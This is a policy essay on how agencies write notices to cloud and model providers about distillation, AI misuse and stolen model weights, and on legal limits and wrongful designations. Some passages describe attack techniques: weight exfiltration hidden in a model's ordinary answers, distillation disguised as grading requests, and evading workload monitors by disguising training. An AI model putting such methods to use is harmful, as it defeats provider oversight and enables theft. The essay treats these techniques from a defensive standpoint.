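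A reasonable default might be for a notice to expire after 30 days if it lists network addresses and after a year if it names a company, with renewal only if an official has looked at the evidence again. The Commerce Department's draft special measures would also have expired after a year. The agency should keep a list of everyone it wrote to, so that it can tell them when it withdraws the notice.

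### What a usable notice contains

The middle column of this table shows an invented notice to a cloud provider about a customer that may be running stolen weights. The last column applies the same list to the September advisory, which had a different purpose and a much larger audience.

| Item | Invented private notice | September 2026 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Company registration number, payment card, two internet addresses | Registered names for four companies, brand names for Alibaba and Z.AI |
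| Period | 3 to 9 March, with exact times | Dates for each company, some of them inconsistent |
| Behaviour | Received about 1,000 gigabytes from a server the thief had used | Detailed, including routes, accounts and types of prompt |
| Confidence | Likely, with low confidence because there is one source | "Likely" for government awareness; no level for the companies' conduct |
| Innocent explanations | The server may have had a new tenant by then | An acknowledgement that distillation can be legitimate |
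| Requested check | Preserve the logs and establish who controls the account | Three broad actions |
| Contact | A named officer with a direct number | None in the opening pages; such advisories usually put general addresses at the end |
| Expiry | 30 days for the addresses, 90 for the rest | A month and a version number, but no review date in the opening pages |
| Reporting errors | An office separate from the investigators | No procedure in the opening pages or in SecureWorld's detailed account |

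The advisory's descriptions of behaviour are stronger than its identifiers. BIS put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, so a provider that searched only for "Z.AI" might miss an existing legal restriction. The agencies also gave no account details or network addresses in their accusations against individual companies, although they recommended that companies share such details with one another.

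Other advisories show that agencies can publish technical identifiers. CISA and FBI's *Threat Actors Deploy LummaC2 Malware to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data from Organizations*, a 2025 warning about software that steals passwords, was issued to share indicators of compromise, the traces defenders can search for. It also cites FBI information and reports from trusted third parties as its basis. Malware leaves traces on many victims' computers, so publishing them reveals less about any one source than publishing a distiller's payment details would.

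The September advisory also mixes different kinds of conduct. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. That may have broken Anthropic's terms, but using a model to write software is different from training a rival model on its answers. A provider needs to know which conduct to look for, because a customer using the model to write software looks like an ordinary programmer.

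The requested actions depend little on the strength of the evidence. According to Help Net Security, providers can send suspected distillers to weaker models and alter the answers they give confirmed ones, in both cases without telling them. If suspicion and confirmation lead to much the same treatment, a provider has little reason to confirm its suspicions.

### Notices about misuse

A notice about misuse should describe what the person did and when, so the model provider can look for the requests in its logs. "Used AI for hacking" would match every professional security tester, but a request for help with a named hospital's login page between 02:10 and 02:40 on 6 May would match very few people. The person could still be a tester hired by the hospital, so the provider should ask to see the contract.

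Evidence for a notice can come from outside the model provider. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers had collected from attackers' own machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. An agency with such a log could send the provider the times of the requests and a few distinctive phrases from them. If the provider found the same requests in its records, those records would independently corroborate the log. The match would still identify only the account, which might be stolen.

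These notices also need to go out faster than the others. An agency that knows of an attack in progress should phone the provider and put the details in writing afterwards.

### Notices about distillation

Distillation notices should focus on links between accounts, because the individual requests often look innocent. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes one technique in which a distiller asks a model to grade answers and explain its criteria in full, as a company that makes homework software would. The explanations reveal how the model reasons, and the distiller can use them as training data.

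High query volume alone doesn't show that a customer is distilling a model. Lawfare mentions a 100,000-query attack on Gemini that Google reported. A company with 100 employees who each ask 40 questions a day would reach that number in 25 days. SecureWorld notes that benchmarking projects and large business customers can also look like distillers.

A better notice would combine several signs, such as 50 accounts that share three payment cards, send variations of the same questions, and switch to a new model on the day it is released. It should go to API aggregators (companies that resell access to many models through one connection) as well as to model providers, because each company may see only a few of the accounts. The agency should also mention known exceptions, such as safety researchers and customers with permission to train on the outputs.

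### Notices about stolen weights

Stolen weights are the hardest case because the thief may need very little computing power to run them. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Eight Nvidia H200 processors, with 141 gigabytes each, could barely hold the model, leaving about 128 gigabytes for the requests it is processing.

Eight processors usually come in a single server, and cloud companies rent out such servers every day. Under the American export rules, eight H200s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000, or about 1% of the 12 million at which the November rule on foreign data centres applies. If the thief compressed the weights to half a byte each, the model would fit on four H200s. A laboratory would need many more to serve thousands of users, but not to study the model or use it for its own hacking.

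Many honest customers rent the same equipment for the same purpose. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters. A cloud provider that can't see inside the server couldn't tell a customer running Kimi K2 from one running a stolen model of the same size. The amount of computing power a customer rents is therefore weak evidence of theft, and if an agency gave providers only the stolen model's size, they would mostly investigate people running free models.

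Cryptographic hashes of the developer's weight files are worth including, because a match would be strong evidence and some thieves are careless enough to leave the files unchanged. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two different files almost never have the same one. The developer could give cloud providers the hashes without revealing the weights. But changing a single number in a file produces a completely different hash. A thief would probably change millions of numbers just by compressing the weights to fit on fewer processors, and further training would change them again. Splitting the files differently or encrypting them also prevents a match. Many providers also can't or won't scan customers' private files.

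Researchers have developed model fingerprints that survive some changes to the model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained models to give a secret answer to a secret question, and the models still did so after further training. A developer could use this to test whether a suspicious public service is running its model. It wouldn't help a cloud provider screen private servers, because the tester has to be able to question the model.

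The best information for a notice usually comes from the break-in itself. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) recommends keeping a developer's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This makes theft harder, and if the weights are stolen anyway, the logs may show when the files left and where they went. With those details, a cloud provider could search for a 1,000-gigabyte upload from a particular address on a particular night. An upload of that size takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, though backups and film archives can be just as large.

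Newer research suggests that some thefts would involve no such transfer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the proposed checks slowed the theft more than 200-fold. Without such checks, the developer might not learn of the theft until the model turned up elsewhere, and an agency would have no transfer time or address to put in a notice.

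Finding a stolen model's weights in a customer's account doesn't prove that the customer stole them. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, anybody could download it from file-sharing networks. Before accusing the customer of theft, an agency should ask the provider to preserve the customer's records and find out where the files came from.

### When the accuser competes with the accused

Companies that sell AI models supply much of the evidence about distillation, and they benefit if governments restrict their Chinese competitors. An agency still has to consider their evidence, since only they have the account records. But their competitors' complaints about this conflict of interest have some merit. CyberScoop noted that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over the data used to train their models.

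ODNI's directive tells analysts to consider a source's access, motivation and possible bias. By that test, Anthropic's evidence about who sent the requests deserves much more weight than its opinion about how the senders used the answers.

The agency should ask for the underlying records instead of a summary, including records of innocent customers who fit the same pattern. If a company identified 500 accounts by their payment details, the agency should ask how many other accounts had similar details but turned out to be innocent. Ideally, it would then give a second model provider the identifiers without the accusation and see whether that provider reached the same conclusion. Payment firms and cloud companies may also have useful records and usually have less stake in the result, although Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI companies.

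A provider can add a statistical watermark to its model's answers by slightly favouring certain words, which makes it possible to test whether a laboratory trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) shows that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the pattern, which can be detected even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Several of the accused laboratories publish their weights, so an independent institute could run the test without their cooperation.

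The test works only if the provider watermarked the answers beforehand. Rewriting the answers would weaken the pattern, and a laboratory might have picked up some watermarked text from public websites. The agencies also wrote that Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. A positive result would still be better evidence of copying than the number of requests.

An agency that cannot corroborate a company's accusation can pass it on privately to the provider, as long as it identifies the source and asks the provider only to check the accusation. It should not publish the accusation as its own finding, because readers would count one claim twice.

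## What a provider does when a notice arrives

Suppose a cloud provider with 100,000 accounts gets an email that claims to come from the FBI. The sender alleges that a customer is running a stolen model, gives a payment card number and two internet addresses, and asks the provider to find the account. No public American standard appears to set out how the provider should respond. A sensible order is to check that the email is genuine, find out whether it creates a legal duty, preserve records, and search the accounts. The provider would then assess how strong each match is, question the matching customers, restrict or close accounts if the evidence justifies it, report back as far as the law allows, and record its reasons.

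### Authenticating the notice and establishing its legal force

When a notice arrives by email, an employee should confirm it by phoning the agency on a number from its official website, not one from the email. An email from a hacked agency account passes technical checks of its origin. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers, and that some of the forged requests came from hacked police email accounts. A forger could also use a fake notice to get a competitor's account closed.

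A public advisory is easier to authenticate. When WaterISAC passed on the September advisory, it included the document's number, AA26-251A, and a link to the original on CISA's website.

The provider's lawyers then need to know who sent the notice and under what power. A licence requirement from a senior BIS official is binding, while a request from CISA is not. If the notice cites no legal power, the provider should ask whether the agency is relying on one. A non-binding letter can still matter under export control law, because it may give the provider knowledge it lacked.

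The provider should preserve records before its own logs expire and before it contacts the customer, who might delete files. It can copy the files without opening them. A formal preservation request under the Stored Communications Act makes preservation mandatory, but a provider can usually keep its own billing and access records without one.

### What a cloud provider can see without reading content

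In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of the providers. They sorted the available information into five categories.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment card, internet addresses, device identifiers | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Hardly at all |
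| Cluster (linked computers) | Power consumption, traffic between computers | Partly, by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
| Node (one computer) | How busy the AI chips and their memory are | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | Providers normally can't see this |

The card number and addresses in the email belong to the first category. The next three categories help the provider estimate what kind of work the customer is doing and how much computing power it has used.

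The simplest way for a provider to infer what kind of work a customer is doing is to look at the hardware they rent. In 2024, a customer who rented tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was probably training a large model. For a more precise answer, the provider can check whether the chips stay steadily busy, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Classifiers had distinguished AI workloads with ten different model designs with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues pointed out that researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves. Real customers use more varied software and hardware. They also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

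Newer tests cover more realistic conditions. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without slowing the chips down. Their classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. A provider could reduce that figure with a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real training.

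Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They could distinguish training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of current readings. An outside inspector could own such a probe, so the data centre could not falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the same problem by measuring how a chip performs set tasks. Both methods are more useful to an inspector who distrusts a data centre than to a provider checking a tenant, because the provider normally controls the computer that takes the readings. Accuracy drops when a customer deliberately disguises training as something else.

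None of these methods identifies whose model is running, so they can't show that a customer's weights are stolen. They may not help much with misuse either. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), dangerous uses may not require enough extra computing power to stand out to a cloud provider.

**Amount of computing power.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula:

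operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. A customer using 500 of them for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would perform 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million × 500, or about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/200 of the old reporting threshold of 10^26. A provider without utilisation data can calculate an upper limit from billing records by assuming 100% utilisation.

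This calculation is best for ruling things out. If an agency suspected this customer of a 10^26 training run, the provider could reply that the run did not happen on its chips that month, but it couldn't rule out that the customer had used other clouds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of providers' records, and *Near-Term Verification Methods* concludes that customer-by-customer accounting would probably need a platform for providers to share information.

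### What a model provider can see, and what resellers hide

A model provider can look at the requests themselves, which makes both misuse and distillation easier to find. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect prompts that get a model to reveal its reasoning, and other tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts. But Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, called the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse a mixed success. She said they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

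A provider can't always tell a customer's purpose from their prompts. A customer with permission to distil a model may send the same questions as one without it, and the Frontier Model Forum says this makes it particularly hard to discourage unauthorised distillation without also discouraging the authorised kind. The provider therefore also has to check whether the customer's contract permits distillation.

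A model provider can also limit how much its staff read. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes an automated system that would keep and inspect a log only when a highly precise filter detected a particular kind of misuse. This is much harder to do with customers who rent hardware and run their own models, because the provider would need better confidential computing tools to check their content without seeing it.

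Resellers limit what both cloud and model providers can see about a customer. A cloud provider may see one reseller's payment details and the combined activity of 300 customers. A model provider sees the prompts, but some aggregators remove the information that would link each prompt to a user, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A provider could then mistake a reseller's 300 small-business customers for one very large distiller, or miss a distiller among them.

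The provider should therefore send the reseller the exact times of the suspicious requests and ask which customer made them. It could also require resellers to attach a stable code to each end customer's requests, so that it can restrict one customer without knowing their name or cutting off the other 299. If a reseller repeatedly refuses to identify or restrict suspects, the provider has a reason to act against the reseller.

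### Why most matches can be false

The provider might have 100,000 accounts, 20 of them malicious. If a test based on the notice catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 18 malicious accounts and about 1,000 others. About 1.8% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

The provider then runs a second test on the flagged accounts. This test keeps 90% of the malicious accounts and 2% of the innocent ones. If the two tests are independent, about 16 malicious and 20 innocent accounts remain.

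| Accounts | Malicious | Innocent | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by the first test | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Also flagged by an independent second test | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| Also flagged by a second test that repeats half of the first test's false matches | 16 | 500 | 3% |

Two tests are independent if an innocent account that fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent account to fail the second. Tests often aren't independent. Suppose the first test looks for accounts that are active all night and the second for unusually high volume. An insurer that processes claims overnight will fail both for the same reason. If half of the innocent accounts flagged by the first test also fail the second, 500 remain instead of 20. In the worst case, the second test flags the same accounts as the first and adds nothing.

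A useful second test is to check payment records. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends comparing account, payment, network and request data. Payment records complement activity patterns because an innocent reason for unusual activity, such as an insurer working at night, wouldn't explain why the customer shares a credit card with 40 other accounts.

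A more specific notice can help more than a second test. Suppose the agency names a server the thief used, and the provider finds that 200 accounts received data from it, ten of them malicious. The first test alone would flag nine malicious accounts and about two innocent ones. The same test gives better results here because one in 20 of these accounts is malicious, instead of one in 5,000.

These error rates are invented, and a real provider would have to estimate its own. It could run the test on long-standing customers it has already verified and count how many the test flags. The provider should also expect to miss some offenders, since each additional test wrongly clears a few. In this example, the two tests together miss about four of the 20.

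### Grading the matches and questioning customers

In the previous section's examples, the threshold was about 9% for an identity check and 80% for closing an account. By those figures, the provider shouldn't contact the 1,018 accounts that failed the first test. It could question the 36 that failed both, but 45% is too low to justify closing them.

A reviewer should grade each match by its details, including matches that don't come from a statistical test. A payment card that matches the notice and was used to pay for an account on the right date is strong evidence of a link to the suspect, while an internet address without a time is weak evidence. A match on a company name alone should rank low until the registration number also matches.

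The questions should give an honest customer a practical way to clear itself. The provider can ask who owns the company, what the servers do and where a particular file came from. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare how they will use the hardware, then comparing their answers with the technical data. If a customer says it renders animated films but appears from the data to be running a language model, the provider has a reason to ask again.

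Suppose that 90% of the malicious customers and only 18% of the innocent ones fail to give a satisfactory answer. Of the 36 accounts, about 15 malicious and four innocent would remain, which just reaches the 80% threshold. But a well-funded malicious customer may give better answers than an innocent two-person start-up with poor paperwork. The provider should therefore check the answers against its own records instead of judging how professional they look.

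### Choosing a response

Cloud providers already have the technical means to cut off an account. They can also take milder steps, such as stopping one workload or reducing the number of chips a customer can use. They can't reliably block a specific model on every account, because that would require looking at customers' code or data.

| Response | Harm to an innocent customer | Chance to contest it |
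|---|---|---|
| Questions | Staff time, and perhaps disclosure of business plans | The customer can answer |
| Rate limits | Slower work and missed deadlines | Good, if the provider announces the limit |
| Suspension | The service stops, but the data survive | Good, if the provider gives reasons and replies quickly |
| Closure | The service ends, and the customer may lose its data | The damage may come before the decision |
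| Secretly altered answers | Mistakes in the customer's work, which it may pass on to others | None while the customer is unaware |

The best response also depends on what the customer is suspected of doing. Rate limits work well against distillation because the distiller needs many answers, but they do little against someone running stolen weights on eight chips. Suspending the account would stop that person from using the model on the provider's servers and preserve the evidence, which closing the account might delete.

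Closing an account may only send the customer to other providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others. According to Engadget, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. The agencies alleged that the campaigns continued into mid-2026, so the bans evidently did not end distillation, though they may have made it more expensive.

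### Secretly altered answers

According to Help Net Security, a model provider can follow the September advisory's recommendation on altering answers by switching a suspected distiller to a weaker model, shortening the reasoning, reaching the correct answer by a different route, or varying the style.

The security case for keeping the change secret is fairly strong. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillers automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them. Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a proxy network, a new one took its place. A distiller that doesn't notice the change wastes money and may train its model on inferior data. According to SecureWorld's summary of the agencies' reasoning, suspects could work around the change if providers told them about it.

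But an innocent customer may rely on those answers. If a provider altered answers for everyone who failed the first test in the example above, it would alter them for about 1,000 innocent customers as well as 18 distillers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes could get worse summaries for months and blame its own staff. The Next Web objected that the agencies were advising companies to degrade service for customers they had proved nothing against.

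The secrecy may also fool innocent customers more often than guilty ones. Distillers who check answers for countermeasures may notice the change, but a small business is much less likely to test whether its answers have gotten worse. SecureWorld points out that, now that the recommendation is public, legitimate heavy users may wonder whether their own answers are worse than they should be.

The agencies made an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, saying that providers should tell them about changes to the model. This protects only the people the provider can recognise. Someone who tests models anonymously to avoid special treatment could unknowingly publish results for a degraded model.

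The legal position is also uncertain. If a provider secretly gives a customer a weaker model than the named one they paid for, the customer could claim breach of contract or complain to the Federal Trade Commission about deception. The provider would have a better defence if its terms disclosed the practice. No court appears to have ruled on this kind of dispute.

Providers could keep most of the security benefit with narrower rules. They could alter a suspected customer's answers only after two independent kinds of evidence and a human review, and only in ways that keep the answers correct, such as hiding the detailed reasoning or varying the style. They could exempt medical and other safety-critical uses. After perhaps 14 days, the provider would have to restore normal service, question the customer openly or close the account. An outside auditor could check a sample of cases, and the provider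 could refund customers it had wrongly suspected. Some distillers would escape during that time, but they would probably have noticed a permanent change too.

Help Net Security also mentions differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs to make copying harder. A provider could apply it openly to all customers without singling out suspects, but stronger protection makes the model less accurate and less useful for all of them.

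### What the provider may tell the government

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer communications, storage or computer processing to the public. It generally bars them from voluntarily giving the government customer records or the contents of customers' files. The rule on records is looser when the recipient is private, so a cloud provider may give another company a suspect's payment details without breaking the Act, although privacy law or the provider's own contract may still forbid it.

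In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the FBI that the Act ordinarily bars a provider from even confirming, without legal process, that it serves a particular person. A bank can answer a section 314(a) request because Congress created a procedure for it. A similar search of cloud customers would probably need legislation too, or a subpoena with every request.

The Act sets different requirements for different information:

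| What investigators want | What they generally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, connection times, assigned internet addresses and payment details | A subpoena |
| Other records, such as detailed activity logs | A court order based on specific facts |
| Contents of files and messages | A search warrant |

The provider can disclose information without legal process in several situations. It can do so when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, as an attack on a hospital might. It can also disclose information when necessary to protect its own rights or property. This exception suits a model provider whose product a customer is copying much better than it suits a cloud provider when the stolen weights belong to someone else.

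The Act also lets a provider give the police contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. If staff found a file by searching for it after a notice, the discovery would be hard to describe as inadvertent. The 2015 information-sharing law gives providers another way to share technical indicators while it remains in force.

These rules can also protect foreign customers. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the statute protected the emails of an Indian citizen whose account was on American servers. A customer can sue over a deliberate violation and recover at least $1,000. A provider that relies in good faith on a court order has a defence, but a voluntary notice doesn't count as a court order.

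It is less clear how far the Act applies to chatbots, since Congress wrote it for email and rented computer time. A model provider that stores conversations and processes them for customers seems to offer the kind of service the Act covers. But the protection for stored contents may not apply if the provider's terms let it use the conversations for other purposes, such as training its models. A cautious provider would assume the Act applies.

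In the FBI email example, the provider can search its own records and confirm receipt to the FBI. It should ask for a subpoena before saying whether it found a match.

### When a search makes the provider a government agent

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies acting for themselves. But if a provider searches a customer's files on the government's behalf, a court may treat the search as the government's own, which would usually have required a warrant.

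*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) shows that a search can count as a government search even if the government hasn't ordered it. Federal rules allowed, but did not require, railways to test employees for drugs in certain situations. The Supreme Court held that the government had encouraged the tests strongly enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, though it found them reasonable.

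Appeals courts commonly ask whether the government knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help investigators or to serve its own interests. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had searched the accounts of a man who sexually exploited children. Yahoo had been in contact with the FBI, but the court held that both companies acted for their own business reasons. It also found that copying his records in response to preservation requests was not an unlawful seizure.

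By this reasoning, a model provider that investigates distillation after an advisory is probably not a government agent, because it is protecting its own product. A cloud provider is more likely to be one if the FBI asks it to open a particular customer's disk and it has no interest of its own in the result, and more likely still if a binding notice orders the search. A binding notice gives the provider a clear duty, but it also makes the search look more like the government's.

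The legal risk of a search depends on what the provider searches. Courts have traditionally held that people have little constitutional privacy in a company's business records about them, so checking payment card records is fairly safe. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, and it is unclear how far that reasoning extends to cloud activity logs. Opening a customer's private files is much riskier than checking either kind of record.

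An agency can reduce the problem by giving the provider the facts and leaving it to decide how to investigate. The provider should record any business reason of its own for investigating, such as enforcing its terms. If the agency wants someone to read the customer's files, it should get a warrant.

A successful Fourth Amendment claim might keep evidence out of a criminal trial, but it wouldn't necessarily restore the account. Some customers can't make such a claim. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by American agents, because he had no substantial voluntary connection to the United States. A laboratory in Beijing would face the same obstacle, but an American start-up caught in the same search would not.

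### Identity checks, appeals and recorded reasons

Providers' identity checks vary with the product. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent users most often exploited those routes. These checks affect established companies less than students and founders, who may have the least paperwork to offer.

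Appeal procedures are less developed. Anthropic lets users challenge a ban through an online form and publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals. Google Cloud lets the owner of a suspended project appeal through its website. Amazon Web Services reserves the right to suspend a customer immediately, with notice to the customer, if their use poses a security risk. None of these procedures appears to guarantee that a customer will learn whether a government notice contributed to the decision, or that someone outside the company will review the decision.

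A better appeal would go to an employee who did not make the original decision. The provider would describe the conduct it objected to, even if it had to keep the source secret, and set a deadline for its own reply. The description should be specific enough for the customer to answer, such as "Your account shares a payment card with 40 others" rather than "You violated our terms." The provider should also keep the customer's data until the appeal ends, so that an innocent customer can resume work or move to another provider.

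For every account it examines, the provider should record the notice it relied on, the evidence that matched, the innocent explanations it considered, the customer's replies to its questions and the name of the person who decided. It should keep these records for customers it clears as well as those it restricts, because otherwise it can't tell how often its tests are wrong. The provider can learn of some false matches from successful appeals, but not from customers who gave up and moved to a competitor, or who never knew that it had altered the model's answers to them.

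## When the government names the wrong party

A government can make a wrong designation in four ways.

In cases of **mistaken identity**, the agency has evidence against somebody else. In January 2021, the US Treasury sanctioned Alessandro Bazzoni, whom it accused of helping to sell Venezuelan oil, along with companies it thought he owned. Two of them, a restaurant business in Verona and a graphic design firm in Sardinia, were connected to him only by name. The Treasury removed both from its sanctions list ten weeks later.

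**Weak or outdated evidence.** The agency is looking at the right party, but its facts don't support the accusation, or no longer do.

A notice can describe a lawful activity as malicious when the facts it reports are true but don't show any wrongdoing. The September advisory's complaint that Moonshot distilled the openly licensed gpt-oss-20b may be an example.

Officials may name a party for political or commercial reasons, such as to punish a critic, help a competitor or gain something in trade talks, and find a security reason afterwards.

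American judges mostly ask whether the agency followed the required procedure and had enough evidence, so a company can win or lose without the court deciding whether it was innocent. Of the parties in this section, only the two Italian businesses were plainly the wrong ones.

### Banks that failed before a court could help

FBME Bank was chartered in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014, FinCEN named it a "primary money laundering concern" under section 311, alleging that its customers included a front company for a Syrian weapons research centre. FinCEN had so far only proposed banning its American correspondent accounts, but other banks began to cut FBME off, and within a week Cyprus's central bank had taken control of the branch there.

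FinCEN made the ban final a year later. Christopher Cooper, a federal judge, blocked it the day before it was due to take effect. He found that FinCEN had probably failed to show FBME the unclassified evidence in time for a reply, and had not properly considered a milder measure. FinCEN rewrote the rule, and in 2016 Cooper sent it back again because FinCEN had not answered FBME's objections to its use of statistics on suspicious activity reports. He upheld the ban in April 2017. By then Cyprus had revoked the branch's licence, and Tanzania closed the bank the next month. The lawsuit made the government explain its decision better, but it did not save FBME or show that FinCEN had accused the wrong bank.

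Banca Privada d'Andorra collapsed even faster. In March 2015, FinCEN accused its managers of laundering money for criminal groups from Russia, China and Venezuela. Andorra took over the bank the next day, and its Spanish subsidiary filed for insolvency within a week. FinCEN withdrew the finding in February 2016, explaining that Andorra's actions had removed the danger, but did not say that it had been wrong. The shareholders had sued, but the courts dismissed the case because the withdrawal left no order to overturn, so no American court ruled on the evidence.

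In June 2025, FinCEN accused two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector, of laundering money for drug cartels. It alleged, among other things, that the three had handled payments to Chinese suppliers of chemicals used to make fentanyl. It acted under a 2024 law on fentanyl trafficking that let it ban transfers to and from the three firms without first inviting comments. Mexico's finance ministry replied that the transfers it could trace were ordinary payments to legally registered Chinese companies, and that the US government had sent no proof of a crime. Mexican regulators nevertheless took over management of all three firms the day after the announcement, and later fined them for lapses in their controls.

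FinCEN postponed the ban twice, to October, while the owners sold or wound up most of the businesses. CIBanco sued in August but soon dropped the case, so no court tested the accusation. Outsiders can't tell whether FinCEN had good evidence that it kept secret or destroyed three institutions over lawful trade payments and poor paperwork.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Congress requires the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies can't contract with the department, but the list is also meant partly "to warn others away from listees", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

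The Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list in January 2021, and Xiaomi's shares fell by about 10%. Its main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI and that the company's founder had received a state award as an outstanding "builder of socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras pointed out that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of an infant formula company, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He blocked the designation three days before a ban on American investment in Xiaomi would have taken effect. In May, he did the same for Luokung, a mapping company, after finding that the Pentagon had defined "affiliated" too broadly and had little evidence of a link to the military. The Pentagon left both companies off its next list.

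Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, fought its listing for much longer. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024. That August, WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* relayed a Financial Times report that the Pentagon planned to remove Hesai because the department's lawyers thought they would lose in court. Instead, in October, the Pentagon cancelled the listing and relisted Hesai the same day, citing new information. Hesai lost in the district court in 2025 and won on appeal in August 2026, but the appeal court only ordered a fair procedure and did not order Hesai's removal.

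The drone maker DJI got a mixed result four days before Hesai's victory. One of the Pentagon's reasons was that DJI received help from China's military planning apparatus. The Pentagon's public evidence for this was a news article reporting that a government commission had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) found it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them.

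The Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. It had blacked out its entire explanation on that point, and the appeal court rejected the district court's conclusion that the public evidence was enough. The appeal court sent the case back for further proceedings. According to *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026), the decision leaves DJI on the list.

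The newest list, from June 2026, added dozens of companies, including some in AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that blocks a decision while the case continues) on 7 August. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the judge found factual faults in all three of the Pentagon's reasons. The government's record on this list is therefore poor, although the companies that sue presumably have the best cases.

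### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the company was still challenging the designation in court in late November. Anthropic is a supplier, not a suspicious customer, but the same constitutional rules apply to both.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to "all lawful uses". On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts.

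| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |

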